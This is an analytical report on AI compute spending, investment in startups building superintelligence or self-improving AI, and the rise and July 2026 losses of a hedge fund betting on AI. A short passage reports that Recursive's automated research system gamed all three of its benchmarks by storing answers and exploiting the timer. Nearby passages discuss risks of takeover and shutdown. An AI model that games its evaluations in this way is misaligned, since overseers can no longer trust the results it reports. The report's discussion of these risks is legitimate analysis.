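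Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued on the podcast *Access* in September 2025 that building too slowly was riskier than overspending. Molla, in *Zuckerberg*, quotes him as saying that an AI bubble was "quite possible" and that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that "the risk is higher on the other side". Briefly's *Mark Zuckerberg says he'd rather risk 'misspending a couple of hundred billion'* quotes him at greater length, saying that a company that built too slowly would be "out of position" for the technology that would enable the most new products and create the most value. Fortune (2025) reported that Meta had committed at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028, though its chief financial officer said this included ordinary business operations and hiring.

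Mark Zuckerberg had made nearly the same case to Bloomberg in July 2024, a year before Meta set up its superintelligence lab. He said then that companies might well be overbuilding, but that being behind would leave them out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. The prospect of superintelligence later made this argument more urgent.

Zuckerberg gave the fullest version of this argument on an earnings call in October 2025, when he said Meta would "aggressively front-load building capacity" to prepare for the most optimistic cases. He argued that Meta would be ideally placed if superintelligence came early. If it took longer, the company would use the spare compute to improve its core business, and at worst it would build more slowly until its needs caught up with its capacity. Meta also raised its spending forecasts, and its shares fell 11% the next day.

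The argument rests mostly on demand from customers and advertisers, and self-improvement plays a minor part. In a public letter that July, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves", which he took as a sign that superintelligence was near. He also promised the new lab more compute per researcher than any competitor had. But the reward he described was new products, and Meta's advertising business could use the surplus compute if he was wrong.

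### SoftBank

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has gone further than Zuckerberg in predicting superintelligence. In Riyadh in October 2024, he forecast that AI 10,000 times as intelligent as a human would exist by 2035 and would require 200 million chips and $9 trillion of spending. The following June, he told shareholders that he wanted SoftBank to be the leading platform for "artificial super intelligence" within ten years, a position he compared to those of Microsoft, Amazon and Google in winner-take-all markets.

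In December 2025, Son responded to questions about a bubble by saying that AI would eventually produce at least 10% of the world's output, which would easily repay trillions of dollars of investment. "Where is the bubble?" he asked. That share would be more than $11 trillion a year, so the arithmetic is right on his assumptions. But SoftBank would not necessarily receive the money, since price competition could pass most of it to AI's users.

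Son's case depends on enormous future demand for superintelligence and on the fourth premise of the investment argument, that the winner captures much of the economy. It does not require AI to improve itself, because his calculations would be the same if human researchers built the superintelligence.

### OpenAI and Stargate

In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX announced Stargate, a venture that intended to spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. In its announcement, OpenAI gave American leadership in AI, jobs, "re-industrialization" and national security as reasons, and mentioned AGI only near the end. The announcement contained no forecast of customer demand or mention of self-improvement. OpenAI was seeking support from a new administration, which probably influenced the reasons it chose. At the White House launch,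 SoftBank's Masayoshi Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon" and superintelligence would follow.

By November 2025 OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and Altman answered critics in a long post on X. He wrote that the risk of having too little compute was "more significant and more likely" than the risk of having too much. This adds a claim about probability to the asymmetric-regret argument, because Altman considered underbuilding the more likely mistake as well as the worse one. His evidence was that OpenAI was already limiting how much customers could use its products and holding back features because it lacked capacity. He also wanted to be ready for a time when AI could make scientific breakthroughs using tremendous amounts of compute.

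OpenAI has tied compute to self-improvement elsewhere. When Altman set the goal of an automated research intern by September 2026, he said it would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. This is the workforce argument, but the spending figures OpenAI gave investors followed its revenue forecasts. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030 and more than $280 billion of revenue that year. OpenAI therefore justifies most of the spending by customer demand and treats automated research as a reason to want more.

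### Anthropic's commitments

Amodei was more cautious in public. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2025, he described a "cone of uncertainty" around the revenue Anthropic would have by the time new data centres opened, and said some competitors were taking too much risk. Within a year Anthropic had made very large commitments of its own.

Kahn counted about $750 billion of future compute purchases and leases in Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, and Parekh counted about $800 billion. A week later, Anthropic's amended filing put the total at $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) notes that this total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated compute payments. Anthropic had to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months from the end of September,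 slightly more than its annualized third-quarter revenue.

Anthropic must pay much of this regardless of how much its customers use. Most of them pay by use, and in June 2026 customers had contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a survey of nearly 1,000 companies by the consultancy Bain, in which 40% reported that AI had cut their costs by less than 10%.

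Anthropic expects nearly half of the $895.4 billion to fall before the end of 2030, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). As a rough estimate, $440 billion spread evenly over that period would be about $104 billion a year. If revenue stayed at $68 billion a year, Anthropic would be $36 billion short every year before paying any staff. The $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments it held in June would cover that gap for about three and a half years, or less than two if revenue halved.

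Anthropic would have other ways to cope. It has since raised more money in its listing, and about $213.8 billion of the commitments carry termination rights or depend on conditions not yet met. It could also rent out spare capacity, though perhaps at a low price if demand for AI had fallen everywhere. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, points out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are each a supplier, investor, competitor and customer of Anthropic. A shortfall would therefore hurt them both as sellers of compute and as shareholders.

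Ordering too little compute has also been expensive. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and went from an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter to a loss of $567 million (Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Rolfes told Morningstar that without the capacity, the company "cannot sell the intelligence". In its prospectus, Anthropic says it needs compute both to improve its models and to deploy them. But customers have to pay for all of it, and the company told investors that it must expand revenue rapidly to meet its commitments.

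### Kaplan's figures on training compute

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published evidence that complicates the case for ever larger data centres. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for how labs might slow down. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in capabilities over the past few years, according to an account by the Chinese outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding that figure in a single run.

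A run of that size is cheap by the industry's standards. It would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month at 40% of their peak speed. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost roughly $140 million, while Anthropic spends billions on research compute every quarter.

This weakens the claim that a lab needs the biggest data centre to build the best model. It also weakens the claim that a data centre can protect a lead, since a rival that learned Anthropic's methods could train its own version for a small fraction of what Anthropic spent to discover them. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because labs need vast amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by reward). His two claims are consistent if discovering a better algorithm takes far more compute than using it. In that case, extra compute can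 speed up a lab's discoveries, but it gives a lasting advantage only if the lab can keep them secret.

In a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum writer Vladimir Nesov points out that the figure applies to "most" of the models, which need not include the largest, such as Mythos and Fable. Anthropic also had a policy reason to publish the figure. Some American laws use 10^26 operations as the threshold for regulating frontier models, and the company had been asking since June for a lower one.

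Algorithmic progress does not always free a lab from buying chips, either. Some new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones, so a lab that stopped adding compute would miss part of their benefit. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that this would probably slow self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips only slightly, because labs seem to measure their progress every few months, and the scale of training changes little in that time. If he is right, a lab that already has a great deal of compute could keep accelerating without another data centre.

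### The fall in AI shares in November 2026

Investors had begun to doubt the building programme a month before Kaplan's article. In late October, *Tech stocks crash points to wider AI panic* (Rapley, 2026) described shareholders who still believed in AI but wanted something concrete before investing more. On 5 November, two days after the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, according to The Next Web, and ended about 12% below its October record.

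The reason investors gave most often was that voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict data centres. The bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten around 30% of the American capacity due in 2028. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, quotes the usually optimistic analyst Dan Ives, who now expected growth in the technology companies' capital spending to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still thought they would spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

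Investors also worried about higher interest rates and about whether the spending would pay off. One fund manager told Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), that the market was moving "from the promise of AI to the price of AI". None of the investors in these two reports said self-improvement had become less likely.

The pattern of losses fits worries about construction and debt. During the day, Nvidia fell 9% and its rival AMD 15%. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centres and rent them out, fell 12%, and the cost of insuring its debt against default reached a record. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, which can pay for much of their construction with income from other businesses, fell 2% to 3%.

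Shareholders evidently gave more weight to CoreWeave's debts and lost growth than to the scarcity of its data centres. If new data centres become harder to build, existing ones become scarcer, and a lab that needs more automated researchers should pay more to rent them. Someone who valued compute mainly as a way to win a race might therefore have expected CoreWeave's shares to rise. Two weeks later, investors still paid more than the announced range for shares in Anthropic, which had $895 billion of commitments.

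## Startups founded to build superintelligence or self-improving AI

Some companies younger than Anthropic raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build superintelligence directly, or to build AI that improves itself, before they had anything to sell. Unlike Anthropic's shareholders, their investors cannot use revenue to justify even part of the price they paid. These companies' valuations should therefore show more clearly what the prospect of such AI is worth to investors, although the founders' reputations and the chance to resell the shares also affect the price.

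### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, helped its board dismiss Altman in November 2023 and then helped him return. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher. He told Bloomberg that the company's first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. The founders said they would advance AI's capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. They hoped to "scale in peace" without product launches to worry about.

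A company that sells nothing needs investors to pay for every chip, but Gross told Bloomberg that of all the problems SSI faced, "raising capital is not going to be one of them". The early rounds in this table come from IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026):

| Date | New money | Valuation | Investors | What SSI had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1bn | $5bn | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and others | 10 employees |
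| April 2025 | $2bn | $32bn | Greenoaks, Alphabet, Nvidia and others | No product or published research |
| July 2026 | Reportedly $5bn | Undisclosed | Nvidia | Confidential research, which Nvidia had seen |

The first two rounds add up to $3 billion, the total Sutskever stated in November 2025. Other reported totals conflict. 智东西's *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！* (2026) cites a PitchBook figure of $7 billion before Nvidia's investment, while Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) puts the total so far at $7 billion.

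If both early valuations are post-money, SSI's first investors paid $1 billion for a fifth of the company, and seven months later their shares were worth $6 billion on paper. OpenAI's valuation less than doubled over roughly the same period, so general enthusiasm for AI explains only part of the rise. SSI's founders and stated aim had not changed. Investors may have seen promising results in private, or simply competed for a small number of shares.

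In 2025 Sutskever turned down an offer from Meta to buy the company. Gross left for Meta that summer, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Nvidia invested in SSI to increase its compute tenfold within a year. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, quotes SSI's explanation: "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling." Nvidia is well placed to judge such research, so its decision to invest is better evidence of progress than Sutskever's reputation alone, although Nvidia also had an interest in selling chips.

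By November 2025, Sutskever had become less certain that SSI should release nothing until it had built superintelligence. In an interview that month with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said there was value in letting the public see powerful AI gradually. He also described superintelligence as a system that could learn any job quickly, with many copies pooling what they had learned. Such a system would not have to redesign itself, so SSI's investors are betting on superintelligence but not necessarily on an intelligence explosion.

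In August 2026 Gavin Baker, whose fund owns shares in SSI, said the company's first model would come out that month. According to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a partner at Andreessen Horowitz then said an unnamed model he had tried was the most important release of the year, and observers guessed that it was SSI's. Both men stood to gain from the excitement. Globes reported that SSI had more than 50 employees and that some investors were pressing for progress towards a product. As of early December, there was no sign of a public launch.

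### Recursive Superintelligence

Recursive Superintelligence announced itself on 13 May 2026 with $650 million in funding and a $4.65 billion valuation. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), the company was four months old, with fewer than 30 employees and no product. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, had been chief scientist at the software company Salesforce. GV, the venture arm of Google's parent Alphabet, led the round with the venture firm Greycroft, and Nvidia and AMD also invested.

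Unlike SSI, Recursive has made self-improvement its whole plan. In a launch statement quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, the company called self-improvement the "fastest path to superintelligence." The article adds that Recursive had published no concrete technical results.

GV explained its reasons in a post, *Recursive Superintelligence*. It first claims that the current way of training models is powerful but needs to be complemented by new methods with their own room to improve. This reason for funding research outside the standard approach would apply equally to companies with no interest in self-improvement.

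GV calls "AI is code, and now AI can code" the core thesis and concludes that the self-improvement loop can be closed. Recursive's system would find its own weaknesses, write tests for them and rewrite its code to do better. AI's ability to write code supports the premise that AI can speed up AI research, but it doesn't show that the improvements would compound. A model's abilities come mostly from training on large amounts of data, and the code that runs the training is only part of what has to improve.

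The third step is an analogy with biology. GV reasons that because evolution produced a brain that runs on 20 watts, much more efficient intelligence must be possible, and that engineers who understood the brain's principles could surpass it, as aircraft surpassed birds. The brain shows that there is room for improvement, but it gives little evidence of how quickly engineers could make those improvements, because evolution took hundreds of millions of years.

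Most of the detail in the post is about people. GV writes that companies that define a new category are "human capital companies at their core", and lists the eight founders' achievements. Four employees had worked with one founder, Jeff Clune, on the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that rewrote its own programming tools and raised its score on a coding benchmark from 20% to 50%. The system improved only these tools and did not retrain its underlying language model.

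GV describes Recursive's goal as a system with the ability of "50,000 PhDs" that would work first on AI and then on medicines, batteries and fusion. GV doesn't explain why Recursive would build this system before laboratories with far more compute, how it would keep rivals from copying its methods, or who would pay. Even if the science succeeded, large returns for shareholders would depend on these points.

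GV may not have needed to settle them at a price of $4.65 billion. Under the payoff formula's invented values for the prize, the discount and the chance of collecting, that price is justified if there is about a 1-in-5,000 chance that a decisive loop happens and Recursive wins it. SSI's $32 billion price requires a chance of about 1 in 750. Nobody can tell a 1-in-5,000 chance from a 1-in-50,000 chance by looking at a four-month-old company, so the formula can justify the investment but helps little in setting its price.

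### What Recursive has built since

A month after its launch, the company published Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), which describes a system that proposes an idea, runs an experiment, checks the result and chooses what to try next. It set records on three benchmarks:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| Train the best small language model in five minutes (prediction error, lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
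| Train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| Speed up 235 small programs that run on AI chips (1.0 is the estimated optimum) | 0.699 | 0.754 |

The second result improved on a record that stood at 45 minutes in 2024. A community of programmers, later with help from AI, had already brought it below 80 seconds, and Recursive's system cut the time by another 3%. The gain is small, but beating a record that so many people had worked on is impressive.

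Unlike many research problems, all three tasks have a clear score and give quick feedback. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which tested 18 models on a similar speed contest, expresses doubt that methods found this way would carry over to training real models. The results also show a system improving other programs, but not that its discoveries made it better at finding the next ones. Socher (2026), in a talk also called *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, likewise distinguished truly self-improving research systems from short optimisation runs like these.

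On 7 December 2026 Recursive released Flint, a coding model that anyone can download. It has 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and Socher said it could run on a laptop. Flint gives Recursive something to show users, but it is free and earns nothing directly. The company has also published some of the code its research system produced, which Hanson's UberTool would probably have kept secret. Recursive may be holding back its best work, but so far it has behaved more like a research group building a reputation than like UberTool.

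### A loop through chip design

Ricursive Intelligence, a separate company spelled with an *i*, has a narrower plan. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led the Google project that trained a neural network to arrange the parts of a chip. Google used the method for several generations of its own AI chips, though some chip designers disputed the published comparisons with older methods. SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026) says Ricursive aims to make similar technology available to other companies.

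In this loop, AI designs better chips, the chips train better AI, and that AI designs the next chips. This increases the compute available for research, whereas Recursive is trying to make better use of the compute it has. It is also slower, because a factory has to make each new chip. Suppose design takes 18 months, and manufacturing and testing take nine. If AI cut the design time to one month, a full cycle would fall from 27 months to ten, but it could not fall below nine unless manufacturing and testing also became faster.

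Ricursive raised $300 million at a $4 billion valuation in January 2026. Its investors depend less on an intelligence explosion for their returns than Recursive's investors do. The two largest sellers of chip-design software, Synopsys and Cadence, together earn more than $10 billion a year, and winning a modest share of that market could justify Ricursive's valuation. But if Ricursive sells to every chip maker, it will spread the benefits among rivals instead of giving one of them a decisive lead.

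### Whether the story sets the price

Two other startups raised similar sums that spring with different plans. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had led AI research at Meta, founded AMI Labs on the view that language models will never reach human-level intelligence. The company is developing "world models", which learn to predict how the physical world behaves. AMI Labs is a useful comparison because LeCun has repeatedly dismissed the idea of a sudden intelligence explosion.

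Ineffable Intelligence is a less clear example of a startup building self-improving AI. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, wants the company to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, with systems that learn from their own experience instead of human data. A system could do this without redesigning itself. AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, using a learning method that people had written and that didn't change during training.

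The table compares each company's first large round. It treats the reported valuations of SSI and Ricursive as post-money.

| Company and date | Money raised | Valuation before the money | Post-money valuation | Staff at the time | Product at the time | Thesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSI, September 2024 | $1.0bn | $4.0bn | $5.0bn | 10 | None | Go straight to safe superintelligence |
| Ricursive, January 2026 | $0.3bn | $3.7bn | $4.0bn | Unclear | None | AI designs the chips that train better AI |
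| AMI Labs, March 2026 | $1.03bn | $3.5bn | $4.5bn | Unclear | None | World models |
| Ineffable, April 2026 | $1.1bn | $4.0bn | $5.1bn | Unclear | None | Learning from experience |
| Recursive, May 2026 | $0.65bn | $4.0bn | $4.65bn | 25 to 30 | None | AI automates AI research |

Investors valued all five companies at between $3.5 billion and $4 billion before the new money. Recursive, the company most focused on self-improvement, was valued only 14% higher than LeCun's company, and the difference could easily come from its larger group of founders or from chance. Greycroft co-led both rounds. If investors were paying a large premium for the prospect of an intelligence explosion, these valuations should differ more.

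The founders' reputations are a better explanation, since all five companies had founders whose research was already well known. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation in 2025 for Thinking Machines Lab, which set out to make AI easier to customise and work with. In December 2026 Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, a company with 43 employees that aims to speed up science, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

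Founders' reputations explain who can raise this much money better than they explain the exact valuations. LeCun is more eminent than Socher, but his company had the lower valuation. Some of the similarity between valuations may come from ordinary bargaining. If a lab needs $1 billion for compute and its founders refuse to sell more than a fifth of the company, the post-money valuation has to be at least $5 billion, regardless of what anyone believes about superintelligence. SSI, AMI Labs and Ineffable each sold between 20% and 23%.

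This comparison is only between self-improvement and other ambitious pitches, because all five teams promised AI far more capable than today's. It cannot show how much the same researchers would have raised for a modest product. Investors may value an eminent AI researcher at $4 billion only because they think someone like that could build something enormously valuable.

### Profits without an explosion

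Investors in these companies can profit even if self-improvement stalls, for example if a larger company wants the team. In 2024 Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot maker Character.AI and hire its founders. Character.AI's investors received roughly two and a half times the price set in its previous funding round.

Investors may also have protection if a startup sells for less than its valuation. If Recursive's investors hold the usual right to be repaid before the founders, they would get all $650 million back even if the company sold for $1 billion, nearly 80% below its valuation. This is one reason an investor can accept a valuation that looks too high. The right does not help if the researchers leave, as Gross left SSI, because another company can hire them without buying the startup.

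Investors can also profit from a later funding round at a higher price. Suppose an investor puts $100 million into Recursive and gives it a 50% chance of failing completely, a 30% chance of a sale that returns the money, and a 20% chance of reaching a $30 billion valuation. If new shares dilute the investor's stake by a third, the stake would be worth $430 million in the last case. The average outcome is $116 million, with no superintelligence in any of the three cases. But the later buyers may well believe in an intelligence explosion, so the idea can support today's price even if today's investors doubt it.

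Chip makers have a further reason to invest. Globes expects SSI to repay Nvidia's investment by buying its processors. If SSI spent all $5 billion that way, and Nvidia kept about 75% of the sales as gross profit, Nvidia would recover $3.75 billion and could break even if its shares were worth a quarter of what it paid. This assumes Nvidia would not have made those sales otherwise, but it could probably have sold many of the same chips to someone else. Still, SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, sees the deal as a way to draw a prominent lab away from a competitor.

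The Next Web similarly suggests that Nvidia and AMD saw Recursive as a future customer. Recursive placed its largest order so far with Amazon in July 2026, when it agreed to spend $410 million on Amazon's cloud over several years, equal to 63% of the money it had raised in May. In Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026), an executive says that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute". Amazon will collect its fees even if the improvements do not compound, as long as Recursive can pay.

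### Safety as a purpose and as a selling point

SSI has safety in its name and gives it as the reason for refusing to sell early products. A founder who had left OpenAI after a conflict over its leadership could credibly offer investors and researchers a company free from commercial pressure. But SSI has published no research, so outsiders cannot check whether safety is ahead of capability. SSI also promises to advance as fast as possible, which is compatible with racing.

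Recursive's pitch contains little detail about safety. The company writes on its home page that it is time to scale up "safe, open-ended, recursively self-improving AI" and calls the potential benefits "astronomical". GV mentions the founders' "commitment to safety" in one sentence and their earlier work on automated safety testing in another. Neither company warns that self-improving AI might escape control.

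Recursive's experiments produced a small example of the problem. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI's First Results*, the system tried to cheat on all three benchmarks, using tricks such as storing answers or exploiting the timer, and the company had to keep tightening its checks. Such cheating is easy to catch when the task is to make a program faster, but it would be harder to catch in research whose results take months to assess.

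Socher argues that the fear of a takeover is exaggerated. According to *Richard Socher's startup is teaching AI to build itself* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said at a conference in December that machines would still depend on supply chains and compute, that people would still set their goals, and that a company that had spent billions on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off. The last argument works for visible, expensive failures, like his example of an AI that gives customers $1,000 vouchers in return for good ratings. It is weak for a system that behaves well until it is hard to stop, and Lichtenberg notes that it assumes the AI can be turned off at all.

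Socher also said a universal pause would mainly benefit the companies already ahead. But compounding self-improvement would widen their lead, so a company that is behind should worry more about the race continuing than about a pause, unless it expects to overtake them with a better method.

Recursive raised its money on the promise of self-improvement while its chief executive dismissed the warnings, which suggests that the promise can attract investors without them. The first investors in SSI and Recursive valued each company at about $4 billion before their investment. The rounds were 20 months apart, and AI valuations rose a great deal in between, so SSI's emphasis on safety may still have earned it a premium in 2024.

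## A hedge fund built on a forecast of superintelligence

Leopold Aschenbrenner made a bet similar to that of investors in superintelligence startups, but mainly through the stock market. He could find out within weeks whether he was right, while they may wait years. His firm, Situational Awareness LP, is a hedge fund, a private fund for institutions and wealthy people that can borrow to enlarge its bets. It can also sell short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price.

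Aschenbrenner came from the same circles as many of the people warning about AI. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*, reports that he worked for Bankman-Fried's charitable fund until FTX collapsed. He then joined an OpenAI team working on how to control AI far smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. He said the real reason was a memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models. OpenAI denied this. Two months later he published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness*, and launched the fund at about the same time.

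### From trend lines to a trillion-dollar cluster

The essay starts from two trends. The compute used to train the best models had been growing about 3.2-fold a year, and better algorithms were increasing what each unit of compute could achieve at about the same rate. Together, these amounted to a roughly tenfold gain every year. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a bright high-school student. He reasoned that another jump of that size by 2027 could plausibly produce AGI, including AI able to do an AI researcher's job.

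The next chapter opens with Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine. Once a lab can automate one researcher, it can run a vast number of copies, and Aschenbrenner thought these might fit a decade of algorithmic progress, a 100,000-fold gain at the old rate, into a year or less. He considered the shortage of compute for experiments and the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and judged that neither would prevent the explosion. Nobody had a measurement of the growth condition in 2024, so his argument rests on that judgement.

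Aschenbrenner projected that the largest training cluster would cost tens of billions of dollars in 2026, hundreds of billions by 2028 and more than $1 trillion by 2030. The 2030 cluster would need 100 gigawatts, over a fifth of American electricity production.

His security warnings follow from the same argument. He wrote that American labs were in effect handing their secrets to China, and that the United States would lose its lead as a result, along with the extra time to make superintelligence safe. He used the danger of AI as a reason to stay ahead, as Altman had in 2015.

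Companies will keep building toward the trillion-dollar cluster as long as AI brings in enough revenue, or they expect it to, whether or not an intelligence explosion happens. If self-improvement stalled, they would still have bought the chips and power stations, and investors in the suppliers would still have made money.

### The portfolio

In a podcast interview at the launch, Aschenbrenner said that if the market priced in AGI tomorrow, "you could maybe make 100x". According to Goldman, when an investor asked why he was starting a hedge fund rather than a venture fund, he replied that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the most liquid markets would let him take full advantage of it.

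The first backers included the technology investor Nat Friedman, SSI co-founder Daniel Gross, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. They and others put in roughly $225 million, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026), and Aschenbrenner invested almost all of his own money. His director of research was Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*.

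Most steps of the essay correspond to a group of trades:

| Step in the essay | Positions | What makes the trade pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs keep growing | Chip and memory makers, including Intel, Broadcom, SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk | Chips and memory stay scarce |
| Clusters outgrow the power grid | Bloom Energy, Vistra, Constellation Energy | Data centres pay extra for electricity |
| Clusters need sites | CoreWeave, Core Scientific, IREN, Cipher Mining | Sites with a power connection stay scarce |
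| AI takes over office work | Short positions in software and IT outsourcing | Customers replace software with AI |
| Automated research speeds up the leading labs | Anthropic | The lab keeps its lead and its shareholders can collect |

By the end of 2025, the fund's largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells let a data centre make its own electricity (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). Several other holdings were Bitcoin miners, which already had large buildings with high-capacity power connections and could rent them to AI companies.

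The fund's most successful public investment was in SK Hynix, a Korean maker of the fast memory that AI chips need. The fund first paid about 180,000 won a share, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026), an account of a later letter to investors. The price later reached 2.92 million won, about 16 times as much. The fund also began buying Anthropic shares in early 2025, when the company was worth about $60 billion. At Anthropic's listing price, that investment had risen about 14.8-fold.

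None of the positions that Goldman and 晓静 name is a bet on better security. Only the Anthropic stake depends much on an intelligence explosion, and even that could make money through ordinary sales.

### What the 13F filings leave out

Large investment managers in the United States must report certain holdings on Form 13F within 45 days of the end of each quarter. Aschenbrenner's followers searched his filings for investment ideas. News reports often treated the total value of the listed holdings as the size of his fund, but it is a poor measure of that.

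The form covers shares and options listed in the United States. It omits short positions, most foreign shares, stakes in private companies, cash and debt. The fund's Anthropic stake therefore did not appear, and for most of its history the fund looked as if it had avoided the companies that build AI models.

The form also counts an option at the value of the shares it refers to. An option to buy $100 million of shares might cost $10 million but adds $100 million to the total. Options that gain value when shares fall are counted the same way, so even a bet against a company makes the fund look larger. 13radar's *Situational Awareness*, a page that tracks the filings, shows that options made up 46% of the $4.14 billion the fund reported for September 2025. If those options had cost a tenth of their listed value, the fund would have had about $2.4 billion invested in all the positions it reported.

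| End of quarter | Total on Form 13F | Reported capital at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $4.14bn | Over $1.5bn |
| December 2025 | $5.52bn | Over $4bn |
| June 2026 | About $20bn | Nearly $40bn |
| September 2026 | $1.58bn | Over $10bn |

The December total comes from Residual Research's *Inside Situational Awareness LP's Q4 2025 13F*. The June figure follows from the 92% fall reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026). The total reported in the fund's filings has ranged from nearly three times the fund's capital to less than a sixth of it.

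*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists gains for the fund of 67%, 33% and 56% in the last three quarters of 2025, and 439% in the first half of 2026. These gains would have turned $1 into almost $19. But the fund gained only 47% in the first half of 2025, despite the 67% gain in the second quarter, which implies that it lost about 12% in the first quarter.

### July 2026

The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion in early July, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). Much of its success had come from shares in memory-chip makers, and it had borrowed heavily to buy more of all its preferred investments.

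Then traders grew anxious about how much companies were spending on AI without clear returns. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that SK Hynix and SanDisk fell by about 30% and chip shares had their worst month since 2002. The fund's short positions failed to protect it. It had shorted the memory maker Micron to offset its holdings in SK Hynix and Kioxia, but Micron fell much less than they did. The software and outsourcing companies it had shorted rose by 30% to 50%, so it lost money on those shorts as well as on its holdings.

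The Wall Street Journal's *צדו אותו* (2026) describes how other traders worked out what was happening from rumours that the fund was trying to sell Anthropic shares and from unusual activity in options. Some sold the shares they thought the fund owned, expecting that it would soon have to sell too.

The banks that had lent to the fund issued margin calls, which are demands for more cash or collateral when the assets behind a loan lose value. Aschenbrenner sold shares to meet the calls, which pushed prices down further and led to more calls. He later compared the episode to a bank run.

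By Wednesday 29 July he was trying to sell whatever he could. A group led by the venture firms Greenoaks and Sequoia agreed to buy $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic shares, but he withdrew from the deal on Thursday morning. 张 reports in *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉* that the hedge fund Citadel took over public holdings worth about $16 billion in less than 36 hours. Citadel paid over 10% less than the market price, a discount of roughly $1.6 billion or more.

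Aschenbrenner used the money to repay his lenders. He kept about $10 billion in assets, mostly stakes in private companies, including Anthropic. He told investors that the fund had lost 67% in the month but was still up about 80% for the year.

### How a 17% fall can cost 67%

Roytburg writes that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. With three borrowed dollars, a fund owns $4 of assets for each $1 that belongs to its investors:

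| Fall in the value of the assets | Assets | Debt | Capital left | Assets per dollar of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
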